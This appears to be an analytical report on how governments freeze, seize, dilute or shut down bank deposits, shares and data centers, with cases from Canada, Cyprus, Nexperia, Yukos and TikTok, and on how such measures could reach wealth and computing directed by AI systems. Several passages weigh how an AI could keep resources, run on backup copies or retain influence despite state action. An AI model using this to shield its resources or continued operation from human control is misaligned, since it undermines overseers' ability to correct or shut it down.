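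Financial firms froze about 280 accounts, credit cards and other products, worth around C$8 million in total. According to Jacques, they began releasing them on February 21 and finished by February 24. The freezes lasted less than ten days in all. They also affected people who had not protested, since firms could freeze joint accounts. The investment company Wealthsimple told the Commons committee that it had to freeze customers' retirement savings too, although it thought the savings were unlikely to fund anything illegal.

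The courts took much longer. In January 2024, a Federal Court judge found that there was no national emergency to justify the measures. He also faulted the government for not requiring "some objective standard" before banks froze accounts, as meadowlakeNOW reported. The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the result in January 2026, almost four years after the freezes. The government maintained that its measures were targeted and time-limited, according to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026). In October 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal, as Bronskill (2026) reported in *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*. It will also hear cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups, and the earlier rulings stand for now, according to Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa's Emergencies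 Act appeal*.

The rulings protect bank balances less than they might seem to. Canada's Charter of Rights does not include a right to property. The Court of Appeal found a breach of the right against unreasonable search because firms had to disclose customers' property to the authorities without a warrant. A new order with better procedures might avoid that problem, though the government would still need a genuine emergency.

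Individual owners have also struggled to use the rulings. Evan Blackman, a protester with three frozen accounts, asked a criminal court to halt his prosecution because of the freezes. According to Western Standard's *Freedom Convoy protestor appeals dismissal of Charter challenge over bank account freezes*, the court refused in November 2025 because it found the freezes legally unrelated to his arrest, and he has appealed.

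The order could also reach wealth that a person controlled without owning, because firms had to look for property "owned, held or controlled" by or on behalf of a protester. A law with similar wording could apply to AI-held wealth if it defined AI systems as controllers. Matching accounts to an AI would be harder than matching them to a person. The Canadian police could send banks details such as a person's sex and height, which an AI doesn't have, so a bank would probably have to search for the company or the login instead.

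### The losses of Cypriot depositors in 2013

Cyprus took money from depositors who had not been accused of anything, whereas Canada froze the accounts of people it suspected of breaking the law. Cyprus's two largest banks were failing in March 2013, and international lenders would rescue the country only if large depositors bore part of the cost. The government first proposed a levy on all deposits, including 6.75 percent of those below €100,000, which deposit insurance was supposed to protect. Parliament rejected the levy after public protests. The eventual plan was a bail-in, in which a failing bank's creditors pay for its rescue. It spared insured deposits and imposed the losses on amounts above €100,000.

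The banks stayed closed while officials settled the terms, so depositors couldn't withdraw their money. The Bank of Cyprus used balances from 10 p.m. on March 26 and subtracted what each customer owed it, according to its *Deposit-to-equity conversion*. It converted 37.5 percent of the uninsured money into its own shares and set aside another 22.5 percent in case it needed more. It froze the remaining 40 percent, then released a quarter of the frozen money on April 2, according to the law firm Kyprianou's *Bank of Cyprus Recapitalized*. In July the central bank set the final conversion at 47.5 percent. Former depositors then held around 81 percent of the bank's shares, according to the Bank of Cyprus' *Recapitalisation through Bail-in and Resolution Exit* (2013).

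Suppose an AI-run company had €600,000 at the Bank of Cyprus and no loans. Of the €500,000 above the insured limit, €237,500 would have been converted into shares at €1 each. The bank sold new shares for €0.24 each in 2014, and at that price the company's shares would have been worth €57,000. At Laiki, the other failing bank, the company would have lost the whole €500,000. Listed shares it held in custody at either bank would not have been converted, because they would not have been a debt of the bank.

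Depositors have since recovered very little. The state set up a fund for them in 2018 but made the first payments only in 2025. By October 2026 it had paid 7,160 people €71.3 million, less than 4 percent of total losses of about €2 billion (Cyprus Mail, *Bail-in reimbursement platform to reopen*, 2026). The scheme covered 10 percent of each person's verified losses, up to €100,000 (Cyprus Mail, *Laiki depositors promised further compensation*, 2026). Parliament has approved a budget that adds €50 million to the fund for 2027 (Cyprus Mail, *House approves €50m bail-in relief fund budget*, 2026).

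Courts have mostly accepted the losses as lawful. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that the measures did not disproportionately interfere with the right to property, given the danger to the banking system and the losses depositors would have faced if the banks had collapsed. In April 2026 the Supreme Court of Cyprus dismissed a claim by a Polish woman who had lost around €430,000 at Laiki. She had relied on an investment treaty between Cyprus and Poland, but the court held that EU law took precedence (Cyprus Mail, *Supreme Court rejects appeal over 2013 'haircut' case*, 2026). But international arbitrators awarded nearly €5 million to a Greek woman's family in what appears to be another Laiki case. The family says that Cyprus has not paid (Cyprus Mail, *The €5m award Cyprus won't pay*, 2026).

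The Cypriot case shows that a state can take deposits on a large scale without finding any wrongdoing. It is weaker evidence that a state would take money from AI-run companies alone, because Cyprus acted to save its banks. Cyprus also faced political consequences for hurting so many people, and a measure that affected only AI-run companies would anger far fewer voters. A representative of Cypriot bondholders predicted that the next compensation payments would come just before the 2028 presidential election, because the families who lost money were a major voting bloc. AI systems have no votes, so a government would not have this reason to compensate them.

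### Whether an AI could use the protections

The main legal protections belong to people and companies. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process covers corporations too, and the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of every "natural or legal person". An AI system is currently neither, so its owner or the company it runs would have to bring any claim.

That arrangement works while the owner and the AI have the same goals. Suppose a government freezes $2 million that an AI directs for a company, then offers to release it if the company disconnects the AI. The company can recover all the money by accepting, and a court would probably not find that it had lost any property.

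American forfeiture law protects innocent owners, but its definition of an owner excludes a nominee who exercises no "dominion or control" over the property. A person who lends her name to an account and leaves everything to an AI might therefore struggle to defend the money against forfeiture. She would have a better argument if she could change the password and sometimes overruled the AI, but then the AI would have less control of the wealth.

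Due process often allows the state to take an asset before holding a hearing. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), which concerned two seized cars, the US Supreme Court held that owners have a right to a timely forfeiture hearing but not to a separate early hearing on whether the state may keep the property in the meantime. A company with savings elsewhere could wait for the forfeiture hearing, but an AI that pays for its computing from a frozen account might not be able to.

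Deposit insurance is simpler to use, because the company can claim it no matter who manages its money. In the United States it covers up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank, for each ownership category, and in the EU it generally covers up to €100,000. But it pays when a bank fails, not when a state freezes an account. Spreading deposits across several banks would have reduced a company's losses in Cyprus but helped much less in Canada, where the order applied to every bank.

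### Scoring deposits and securities

| Measure | Deposits | Listed securities |
|---|---|---|
| Control points | Several. The bank, the account's owner or the firm that hosts the AI is enough. | Several, with the broker in place of the bank |
| Time | Hours or days for a freeze, months or years for a contested forfeiture | Much the same, though the state must sell the securities to get cash |
| Reach of one state | Full over banks on its territory, weaker abroad | Full over local brokers, weaker when a foreign firm keeps the customer's account |
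| What the state gets | Nothing from a freeze, and cash from forfeiture | Nothing from a freeze, and assets it can usually sell quickly from forfeiture |
| Cost and harm to others | Low for one account, though staff and joint owners may suffer. Very high for a general taking. | Low for one account, but large forced sales may depress prices |

States can very easily reverse an AI's holdings of deposits and securities. Large holdings are no safer, as Western governments showed when they froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A law-abiding AI still has some security where the government must prove wrongdoing in an independent court. It has much less where officials can act before proving anything and the account's owner would willingly give up the AI to recover the money.

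## Company shares

What an AI can do with company shares depends on the rights attached to them. An ordinary share gives its holder a vote at shareholders' meetings and part of any profit the company pays out. A holder with enough votes can choose the directors, who decide what the company does with its factories, patents and cash. The company owns these assets, so someone with 60 percent of the shares in a shipping company can't take one of its ships, but can appoint directors who will sell one.

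Suppose an AI directs a holding company that owns 60 of the 100 shares in a data-center operator. The operator pays out $20 million a year, so the holding company receives $12 million for the AI to spend. The votes may matter more to the AI, because they elect the directors, who decide which customers get to use the machines. A state could block either the income or the votes without blocking the other.

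### Ways to take profit, votes or title

| Measure | Profit | Vote | Title | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend block | Out of reach | Kept | Kept | Since 2022 Russia has made companies pay many Western shareholders' dividends into restricted accounts. |
| Suspended voting rights | Usually kept | Lost | Kept | EU countries can suspend the votes of someone who buys a large stake in a bank without approval. |
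| Trusteeship | Usually held for the owner | Passes to the trustee | Kept | In 2022 Germany put the German subsidiaries of Rosneft, a Russian state oil company, under a German regulator. |
| Forced sale | Exchanged for a price | Lost | Passes to the buyer | In 2022 Britain ordered the chipmaker Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of a factory in Wales. |
| Dilution | Shrinks | Shrinks | Kept | In 2008 the US government took almost 80 percent of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. |
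| Nationalization | Lost | Lost | Passes to the state | In 2008 Britain nationalized the failing bank Northern Rock within days of introducing the bill. |

Dilution can take away a shareholder's control without reducing the value of its shares. If the data-center operator issues 200 new shares to the state at the full price of $5 million each, it receives $1 billion and is now worth $1.5 billion. The holding company's 60 shares are still worth $300 million, but they now carry 20 percent of the votes instead of 60 percent. An AI that wanted only income might not mind, but one that wanted control of the machines would have lost the majority it needed.

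### The Dutch intervention in Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that perform single functions in cars, such as controlling headlights. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech's controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive.

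On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. The act lets ministers order companies to keep goods available for an emergency. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*, his order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for up to a year. Karremans said Zhang had been moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company of his own. In a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025), he insisted the state had become a supervisor and not taken control. That was fair, because the order let him block or reverse decisions but not run the company.

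A court went further and removed the people in charge. On October 1, Nexperia's other directors applied to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal for company disputes. Within hours, and without hearing Zhang or Wingtech, the chamber suspended Zhang, appointed an independent director and put Wingtech's shares under an administrator. The lawyer Hennis (2025) writes in *Nexperia* that the chamber had never before granted such measures without a hearing. It heard the other side a few days later and kept the measures in place. The government joined the case to explain its order but denies responsibility for Zhang's suspension.

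The court relied on ordinary company law. According to Hennis, it found that Zhang had told Nexperia to order €200 million of products that it did not need and could not use from a struggling company in which he had a controlling interest. A court could make a similar finding against an AI that had one of its companies buy unnecessary computing time from another. This would not require new law about AI, because the court could act against the human or corporate director who had carried out the AI's decision.

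Wingtech still has title to Nexperia through a subsidiary, Yuching Holding. The administrator holds all the shares but one, which Yuching kept so it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information. In *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal denied that the transfer was an expropriation, because it is temporary and only deprives Yuching of its majority vote.

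China responded on October 4 by requiring export licenses for chips from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, but about 70 percent of its capacity for turning them into finished chips is in Guangdong, according to Chan and Chan's Associated Press article *A crisis at chipmaker Nexperia sent automakers scrambling. Here’s what to know*. Nexperia accounted for only about 5 percent of revenue in its segment of the car-chip market, but a car may contain hundreds of its parts. Honda stopped a Mexican factory that can make 200,000 vehicles a year. Nissan set aside 25 billion yen for supply risks, and several European carmakers drew on their chip reserves.

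Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after China began to approve exports again. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presented the suspension as a constructive response to a show of goodwill. Nexperia still had to tell the minister if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites. Wingtech did not get its votes back, because the court's measures were separate from the order. Karremans told parliament that those measures made him more confident about suspending the order.

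By then Nexperia's Chinese units had stopped following instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen, and headquarters had stopped sending them wafers. In November 2026 the head of Nexperia China, John Chang, said the unit had developed a local supply chain from design to manufacturing but was still moving existing products over to it (ABC Color, *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos*, 2026). The Dutch company still has title to the Chinese units but cannot control them, and Wingtech is in roughly the same position with the Dutch company.

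China's retaliation therefore undid part of what the Dutch had gained. Karremans had wanted to keep wafer production in Europe and keep the European and Asian factories dependent on each other. Wafer production stayed in Europe, but the Chinese factories are becoming less dependent on it. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace what it lost.

Chinese and Dutch courts are giving conflicting orders. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets, mainly stakes in the Chinese units, until August 2029. In November it also barred the sale or dilution of Nexperia's shares, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*. On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to use that ruling to obstruct Nexperia, or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says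 the order has no effect in China.

The officials appointed by the Dutch court may now ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the officials have already proposed leaving it with the Chinese units and a minority stake in the rest, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech and say they are not preparing to sell a majority stake. Lianhe Zaobao's *安世半导体CEO：仍有可能与中国业务重新整合* (2026) reported that Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said Wingtech should receive fair compensation if a sale began.

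Wingtech has lost most of the benefit of ownership. Its revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, a drop Yicai Global links to the dispute. Its auditor could not verify 57 percent of its assets, mostly because they were held by Nexperia companies that Wingtech could not access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026).

The Dutch took control in about a day, and more than a year later Wingtech had not regained it despite China's support. An AI-run company might have no government willing to retaliate for it. If its human owners came from a powerful country, that country might help them recover their shares, but it would have little reason to insist that the AI vote those shares again.

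### Yukos and TikTok

Russia broke up the oil company Yukos much more slowly, and without first taking its shares. Police arrested the main shareholder, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, in October 2003. The tax authorities then demanded more than $20 billion in back taxes and penalties, while courts froze assets that Yukos could have sold to pay. In December 2004 the state auctioned the company's largest production unit for about $9.4 billion. The winning bidder was a two-week-old firm, which Rosneft bought within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, leaving its shareholders with shares in a company that had no assets.

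The majority shareholders had begun arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investments in energy. In 2014 the arbitrators ruled that Russia had expropriated their investment and awarded them about $50 billion. A Dutch court annulled the award in 2016, an appeal court restored it in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's final challenge in October 2025. By then interest had raised the debt above $65 billion. Russia has not paid, and the shareholders have had to look for Russian state property to seize in other countries, where immunity laws protect much of it.

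The Yukos case shows that a state can reverse a shareholding with tax law alone, if its courts cooperate. The shareholders won their case, but after 20 years of litigation they still have not been paid. A similar victory may do little to help an AI that needs its dividends to pay for computing.

The United States used a forced sale against ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok. A law of April 2024 gave ByteDance 270 days to give up control of TikTok's American business. The law threatened app stores and hosting firms with penalties of up to $5,000 per user if they kept serving the app, rather than transferring any shares itself. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Donald Trump then postponed enforcement several times while the governments and companies negotiated. China also had some power over the outcome, since its export rules cover the algorithm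 that recommends videos.

The deal closed in January 2026, about 21 months after the law passed. A new joint venture took over American users' data, content moderation and the security of the algorithm. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each received 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the law's 20 percent limit, and other investors hold the rest. ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the venture and still controls TikTok's advertising and online shopping in the United States.

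ByteDance did much better than the Yukos shareholders because it had something the buyers still needed. Vice President JD Vance put the price of the American business at around $14 billion, well below many outside estimates, but ByteDance still gets a share of its revenue. An AI whose company had to sell a business might keep some influence if the buyer continued to use its services. A government that feared the AI's influence would probably prohibit such an arrangement.

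### Who receives compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, which normally means the market price. If the government nationalized the holding company's $300 million stake in the data-center operator, it would owe about $300 million. This discourages a government that wants money, since it would gain little by buying the shares at full price, but it is less of a deterrent to one that is willing to pay to end the AI's control of the data centers.

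A government may also owe no compensation. Courts do not treat ordinary taxes or a valid criminal forfeiture as takings that require it. In the TikTok case, a federal appeals court rejected ByteDance's takings claim partly because the law still allowed ByteDance to sell the business. Northern Rock's shareholders received nothing because the law required the valuer to assume that the bank had no state support, without which it was worthless. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this result in 2012.

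Compensation gives even less protection against the loss of votes. The Dutch court's view that Wingtech still owns Nexperia makes it harder for Wingtech to claim the price of the company. Hennis argues that putting shares in trust may conflict with the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights, and Wingtech has challenged the measures. But a state could suspend an AI's votes, leave its dividends alone and have a good argument that it had taken no property.

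Foreign shareholders may also be able to take a state to international arbitration under an investment treaty. These treaties protect citizens of the other treaty country and companies formed there. In the Yukos case, the claimants were holding companies in Cyprus and the Isle of Man, and Russia objected that Russians controlled them. The arbitrators held that the companies' place of formation was enough. An AI-run company formed abroad could therefore probably bring a claim, although some treaties let states refuse protection to companies that do no real business where they are registered. A company formed in the state that took its shares usually could not bring a treaty claim.

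An AI has no nationality, so it could not use these treaties in its own name. In the United States, the takings clause protects foreigners, but a federal statute lets them sue in the main court for large takings claims only if their own government gives Americans the same right. An AI has no government that could meet this condition.

An AI is not a legal person, so the holding company would have to claim instead, as with a frozen bank account. The AI would benefit from the $300 million only if it still ran the company.

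### A fund with small stakes in 200 companies

An AI could hold many small stakes instead of one large one. Suppose it directs a $20 billion fund that owns 4 percent of each of 200 companies in 30 countries, and each stake is worth $100 million. A country home to seven of the companies could take stakes worth $700 million, or 3.5 percent of the fund. Taking the whole portfolio this way would require all 30 countries to act, and some might hold back to avoid frightening other investors.

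Although the stakes are spread across 200 companies, one fund holds them all. One country registers the fund, licenses its management company and can order that company to stop using the AI. The AI would then lose the use of all $20 billion at once, while the fund would keep every stake and its investors would lose nothing. This neutralization would not require contacting any of the 200 companies.

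States can also freeze shares through the custodians that hold them. Large funds usually rely on a few custodians, and the biggest global ones are American banks, so the United States might be able to freeze much of a fund's portfolio even if the fund were registered in Europe. In June 2022 the EU imposed sanctions on Russia's National Settlement Depository, through which Russians held foreign securities. Millions of investors lost access to shares in companies around the world, although the EU had not accused them of anything. Diversifying across companies and industries did not protect them, because they held all these shares through the same institution.

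Small stakes would also give the AI dividends and some influence but little control over any company's assets, because a 4 percent holder can seldom choose a director without support from other shareholders. A company can easily do without one small shareholder's vote, so a government could suspend the fund's votes without harming employees or customers. Dispersing the shares therefore makes the fund harder for foreign governments to reverse, but does almost nothing to protect it from its home government or the government that supervises its custodians.

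### Scoring shares

| Measure | Controlling stake in one company | Small stakes held through a fund |
|---|---|---|
| Control points | Several. A court can replace the directors or suspend the votes, and the holding company's owner can dismiss the AI. | Several. The fund's regulator, the management company or, for most of the shares, a custodian is enough. |
| Time | As little as a day for votes, days to years for title | Days for a freeze, probably longer to replace the manager |
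| Reach of one state | Full over the company's legal form, but weak over subsidiaries abroad | Full for the fund's home state, small for a state that hosts a few of the companies |
| What the state gets | Possible control of a business, and its value if it nationalizes without full compensation | Little from removing the AI, and assets it can sell from forfeiture |
| Cost and harm to others | Potentially very high if the company supplies others or another state retaliates | Low if only the AI loses control, higher if the fund's investors lose money too |

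A controlling stake gives an AI some security when many people depend on the company, because a clumsy intervention could stop production, as it did at Honda. But the state can often keep the company running and remove only the AI. Employees and customers would then have little reason to object, and the other shareholders might welcome the AI's removal.

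## Computing hardware and data centers

A controlling stake in a data-center company could give an AI votes, dividends, and access to the kind of machines that AI systems run on. An AI that manages a company's money can still draft an appeal after a state freezes the company's bank account, but if the state switches off the chips the AI runs on, the AI stops and any appeal depends on a person.

An AI can direct machines other than the ones it runs on. An AI running in Ohio could manage a company that rents out chips in Oregon, and if it lost the Oregon site, it would lose income but keep running. It might even survive losing the Ohio machines if someone has kept a copy of the trained model and will pay to run it elsewhere. The AI is most vulnerable when a single site both runs it and earns the money for its electricity.

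### Why large sites are easy to find and stop

A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, about as much as 80,000 American homes. A site that takes this much from the public grid needs its own substation and has to negotiate at length with the utility, which then meters every hour of its use.

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, so the site also needs rows of large cooling units, usually outdoors. Researchers can estimate a site's capacity from satellite images of these units. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, uses this method among others in its ranking *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). In November 2026 the largest site was Anthropic and Amazon's at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW. For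 comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch expects about one in five of its estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, but a government could ask the utility for the meter readings.

The same features make a site easy to stop. The utility can cut the power at the substation, and any backup generators will run only until their fuel runs out. Without cooling, the chips overheat and shut down within minutes. A site that loses its network cables can keep computing but cannot serve customers.

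Chip makers' power over a site takes longer to have an effect. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. None of the three can easily stop a data center that already has its chips. But an AI that wants to expand its site or replace worn-out chips would need their products, and a government that controls their sales could block the purchase.

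### The case for governing AI through hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that hardware is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Hardware is detectable because large sites need so much power, cooling and space. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speeds. The paper lists the small number of suppliers as a fourth advantage for governments. It contrasts chips with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once they are public.

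Their argument mainly concerns training the most advanced models, which takes tens of thousands of chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a trained model takes perhaps a few dozen, and they warn that such small deployments are extremely difficult to detect. A valuable data center is therefore easy to find, but the AI that directs it may be running in an ordinary-looking server room. Finding a data center also does not show which models are on its machines, unless the operator monitors its customers and reports what it learns.

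Large sites have become more conspicuous since 2024. The paper described AI supercomputers that drew dozens of megawatts, and the New Carlisle site now has more than 1,000 megawatts. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch estimates that its public database of large sites covered about 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. Most of the rest is probably in smaller sites, since Epoch looked for the largest first.

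American officials, however, have lost a source of information that the paper described. An October 2023 executive order required companies to report the location and computing power of their large clusters, but President Trump revoked it at the start of his second term.

Congress is now close to requiring checks on where exported chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the approved version did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off, but a congressional press release quoted in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* listed location verification among its requirements.

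In early December, congressional leaders agreed to put the measure into the annual defense bill, which Congress still had to pass. This version would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since said it will require many foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its tracking software, which would let the US government audit where the chips are.

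If an AI-run company owned American chips in Malaysia, American officials could use these checks to find out which building the chips were in. The officials would still need help from Malaysia, or from a firm with access to the machines, to switch the chips off.

### Closing a cloud account

The mildest option is for a cloud provider, which rents out computing over the internet, to cancel the AI's login and rent the machines to someone else, without shutting any down. Most providers' contracts allow this if a customer breaks the rules or creates a legal risk. A state can compel it through sanctions on a foreign customer or a court order against a lawbreaker, but American law appears to give officials no general power to make a provider drop a law-abiding American customer.

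Cancelling a cloud account takes minutes, so the likely delay is the time officials need to issue an order. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other cloud services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, within days of the EU imposing sanctions on it. India had not approved the sanctions, but Microsoft had its own reasons to comply with EU law. It restored the services about a week later, after Nayara had sued.

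The United States is extending its controls on chip sales to chip rentals. Eastland reports that a November 2026 Commerce Department rule took a first step toward blocking Chinese firms' access to clusters that could train advanced AI. That rule is based on the customer's nationality, but a later one could in principle be based on whether an AI makes the customer's decisions.

### Permits and grid connections

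On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the state's main grid. Companies had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centers, although demand on the grid had never exceeded 91 gigawatts. In his letter, Abbott cited the risk to the grid and some data centers' failure to answer a state survey on their water and power use, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026).

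A governor's letter halted more than 1,800 projects within days. The grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), stopped classifying and studying the applications and said that no new data center could switch on before passing the checks. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* notes that ERCOT had to ask the state's utility commission to excuse it from its own rules, and that it missed an August 7 deadline for classifying projects. In August, ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, according to *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026).

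A company that has borrowed $3 billion at 8 percent to build a site pays $80 million in interest during a four-month delay in switching it on.

The pause had limits, however, and did not disconnect data centers that were already running. About 50 Texas counties are outside ERCOT's region, and The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) adds that sites generating all their own power might also be exempt. The order covered data centers of every size, but ERCOT planned its two reviews only for projects of at least 25 or 75 MW. ERCOT would let a company explain any inconsistency in its claims about a project before removing the project from the queue.

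A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, applies to some sites after they open. When a power shortage forces utilities to cut customers off, they must include non-critical large users that connected after 2025. This power is meant for emergencies and would not let Texas permanently disconnect a site because an AI controlled it. But the law requires equipment and procedures for disconnecting large sites, which a later law could use for other purposes. The 2026 audit also covers who owns and controls each project, so Texas might learn before a project opened that an AI was directing it.

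### Export and servicing controls

Export controls restrict where chips can be sent. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license to export advanced chips, and it can do so much faster than Congress can pass a new law. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China, effective immediately. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion as a result.

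These controls do not stop a machine that is already installed, but they can make it hard to sell. A bill that a House committee approved in January 2026 would require a license to export certain chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Under such a rule, the AI-run company in Malaysia would still own its chips and could use them, but it might need American permission to sell them, even to another company in Malaysia.

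Congress is also considering controls on repairs. The Match Act, another part of the defense package, would require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted chipmaking tools in China. This would affect chip factories directly, but data centers only through the supply of new chips. A government could similarly forbid server makers from supplying parts and software updates to a data center, which would then lose capacity over months or years as its machines failed.

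Smuggling limits the effect of export controls. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. An AI that obeyed the law would not smuggle chips, so the controls would restrict it more than they restrict criminals.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fulfill them before other orders if the president considers this necessary or appropriate for national defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that meeting the need in another way would seriously disrupt civilian supply.

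Under a priority order, a data center would keep running but do other work. If a company had 10,000 chips and the Pentagon ordered the use of 8,000 for a year, the AI that ran the company would control only the remaining 2,000. The company could spend the Pentagon's payments freely, but if chips were scarce enough to justify the order, it might not be able to buy equivalent machines. Federal rules generally give a company 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject a priority order, so the AI could lose most of its computing power within a month.

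Priority orders under the Defense Production Act are routine in defense contracting, but there is no clear precedent for using one to take control of an AI system. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, said the government had never used the act to dictate a company's terms of service or make it produce something it considered unsafe, according to WTOP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Ordering computing time from a data center would be closer to the act's normal use, since the operator already sells it.

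Congress has to keep renewing most of the Defense Production Act's powers, which lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The powers were due to expire again on September 30, 2026, but The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump invoked part of the act for oil production on October 22, so Congress had presumably extended it. A pending bill would allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

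### Compulsory purchase and physical seizure

The US government can buy a data center against the owner's will if it pays just compensation, as it must for shares. For land and buildings, a federal agency can file a declaration in court, deposit its estimate of the price and receive title at once, though a dispute over the final price may last years. The government has used this procedure in recent years to take land for the wall on the Mexican border. No government appears to have bought an AI data center by compulsory purchase.

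The president would need authority from Congress for such a purchase. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because no law allowed the seizure. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in the 1950s.

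A legislature can quickly give a government the authority to control privately owned facilities. In April 2025, the Chinese owner of British Steel was preparing to close its blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. Britain's Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law that day. The law let ministers order the company to keep the furnaces running, and let them enter the works by force if it refused. The owner kept legal title. A similar law for data centers could give a government practical control of them within a weekend.

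Police can also seize hardware with a warrant if they suspect a crime. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash in a smuggling investigation. Taking a whole data center would be much harder. An eight-chip server like the one Sastry and colleagues use as an example draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so a site with 100 MW for its servers could power about 9,800 of them. At around 130 kilograms each, they would weigh nearly 1,300 tonnes. The police would probably leave the servers in place, lock the doors and cut the power or network. To use the machines, the state would also need the staff who knew how to run them.

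### Falling chip prices

New chips reduce the value of old ones. Epoch AI found that the computing performance a dollar buys improves by 37 percent a year, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. If so, the same performance costs about 73 percent as much a year later (1 ÷ 1.37). A state that seized $1 billion of new chips could then expect them to be worth about $730 million after one year and $390 million after three. A shortage could keep the price of used chips higher, but they use more electricity than new ones, which could push it lower.

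A three-year forfeiture case could cost the state most of the chips' resale value, unless a court allowed an early sale. The same amount in a frozen bank account would keep its face value. A government short of money would prefer the account, but one that wanted computing power could use the chips immediately.

The fall in prices also makes compulsory purchase cheaper. A government that only wanted to end an AI's control of a site would pay less for three-year-old chips than for new ones. But the grid connection may hold or even gain value, as the long queue in Texas suggests, and a government might want the site mainly for that connection.

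### Owned and rented capacity

Most AI developers rent at least some of their machines. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, once the world's largest AI data center, and Anthropic as its user. An AI-run company could do the same on a small scale by renting a few hundred chips by the hour.

A company that owns its machines can sell them, borrow against them and defend its ownership in court. If the government takes them, it may owe the company compensation. A company that rents has only a contract, and if the provider lawfully ends it, the company may get back unused credit but has no machines to be compensated for. The state acquires nothing either, so this is a neutralization.

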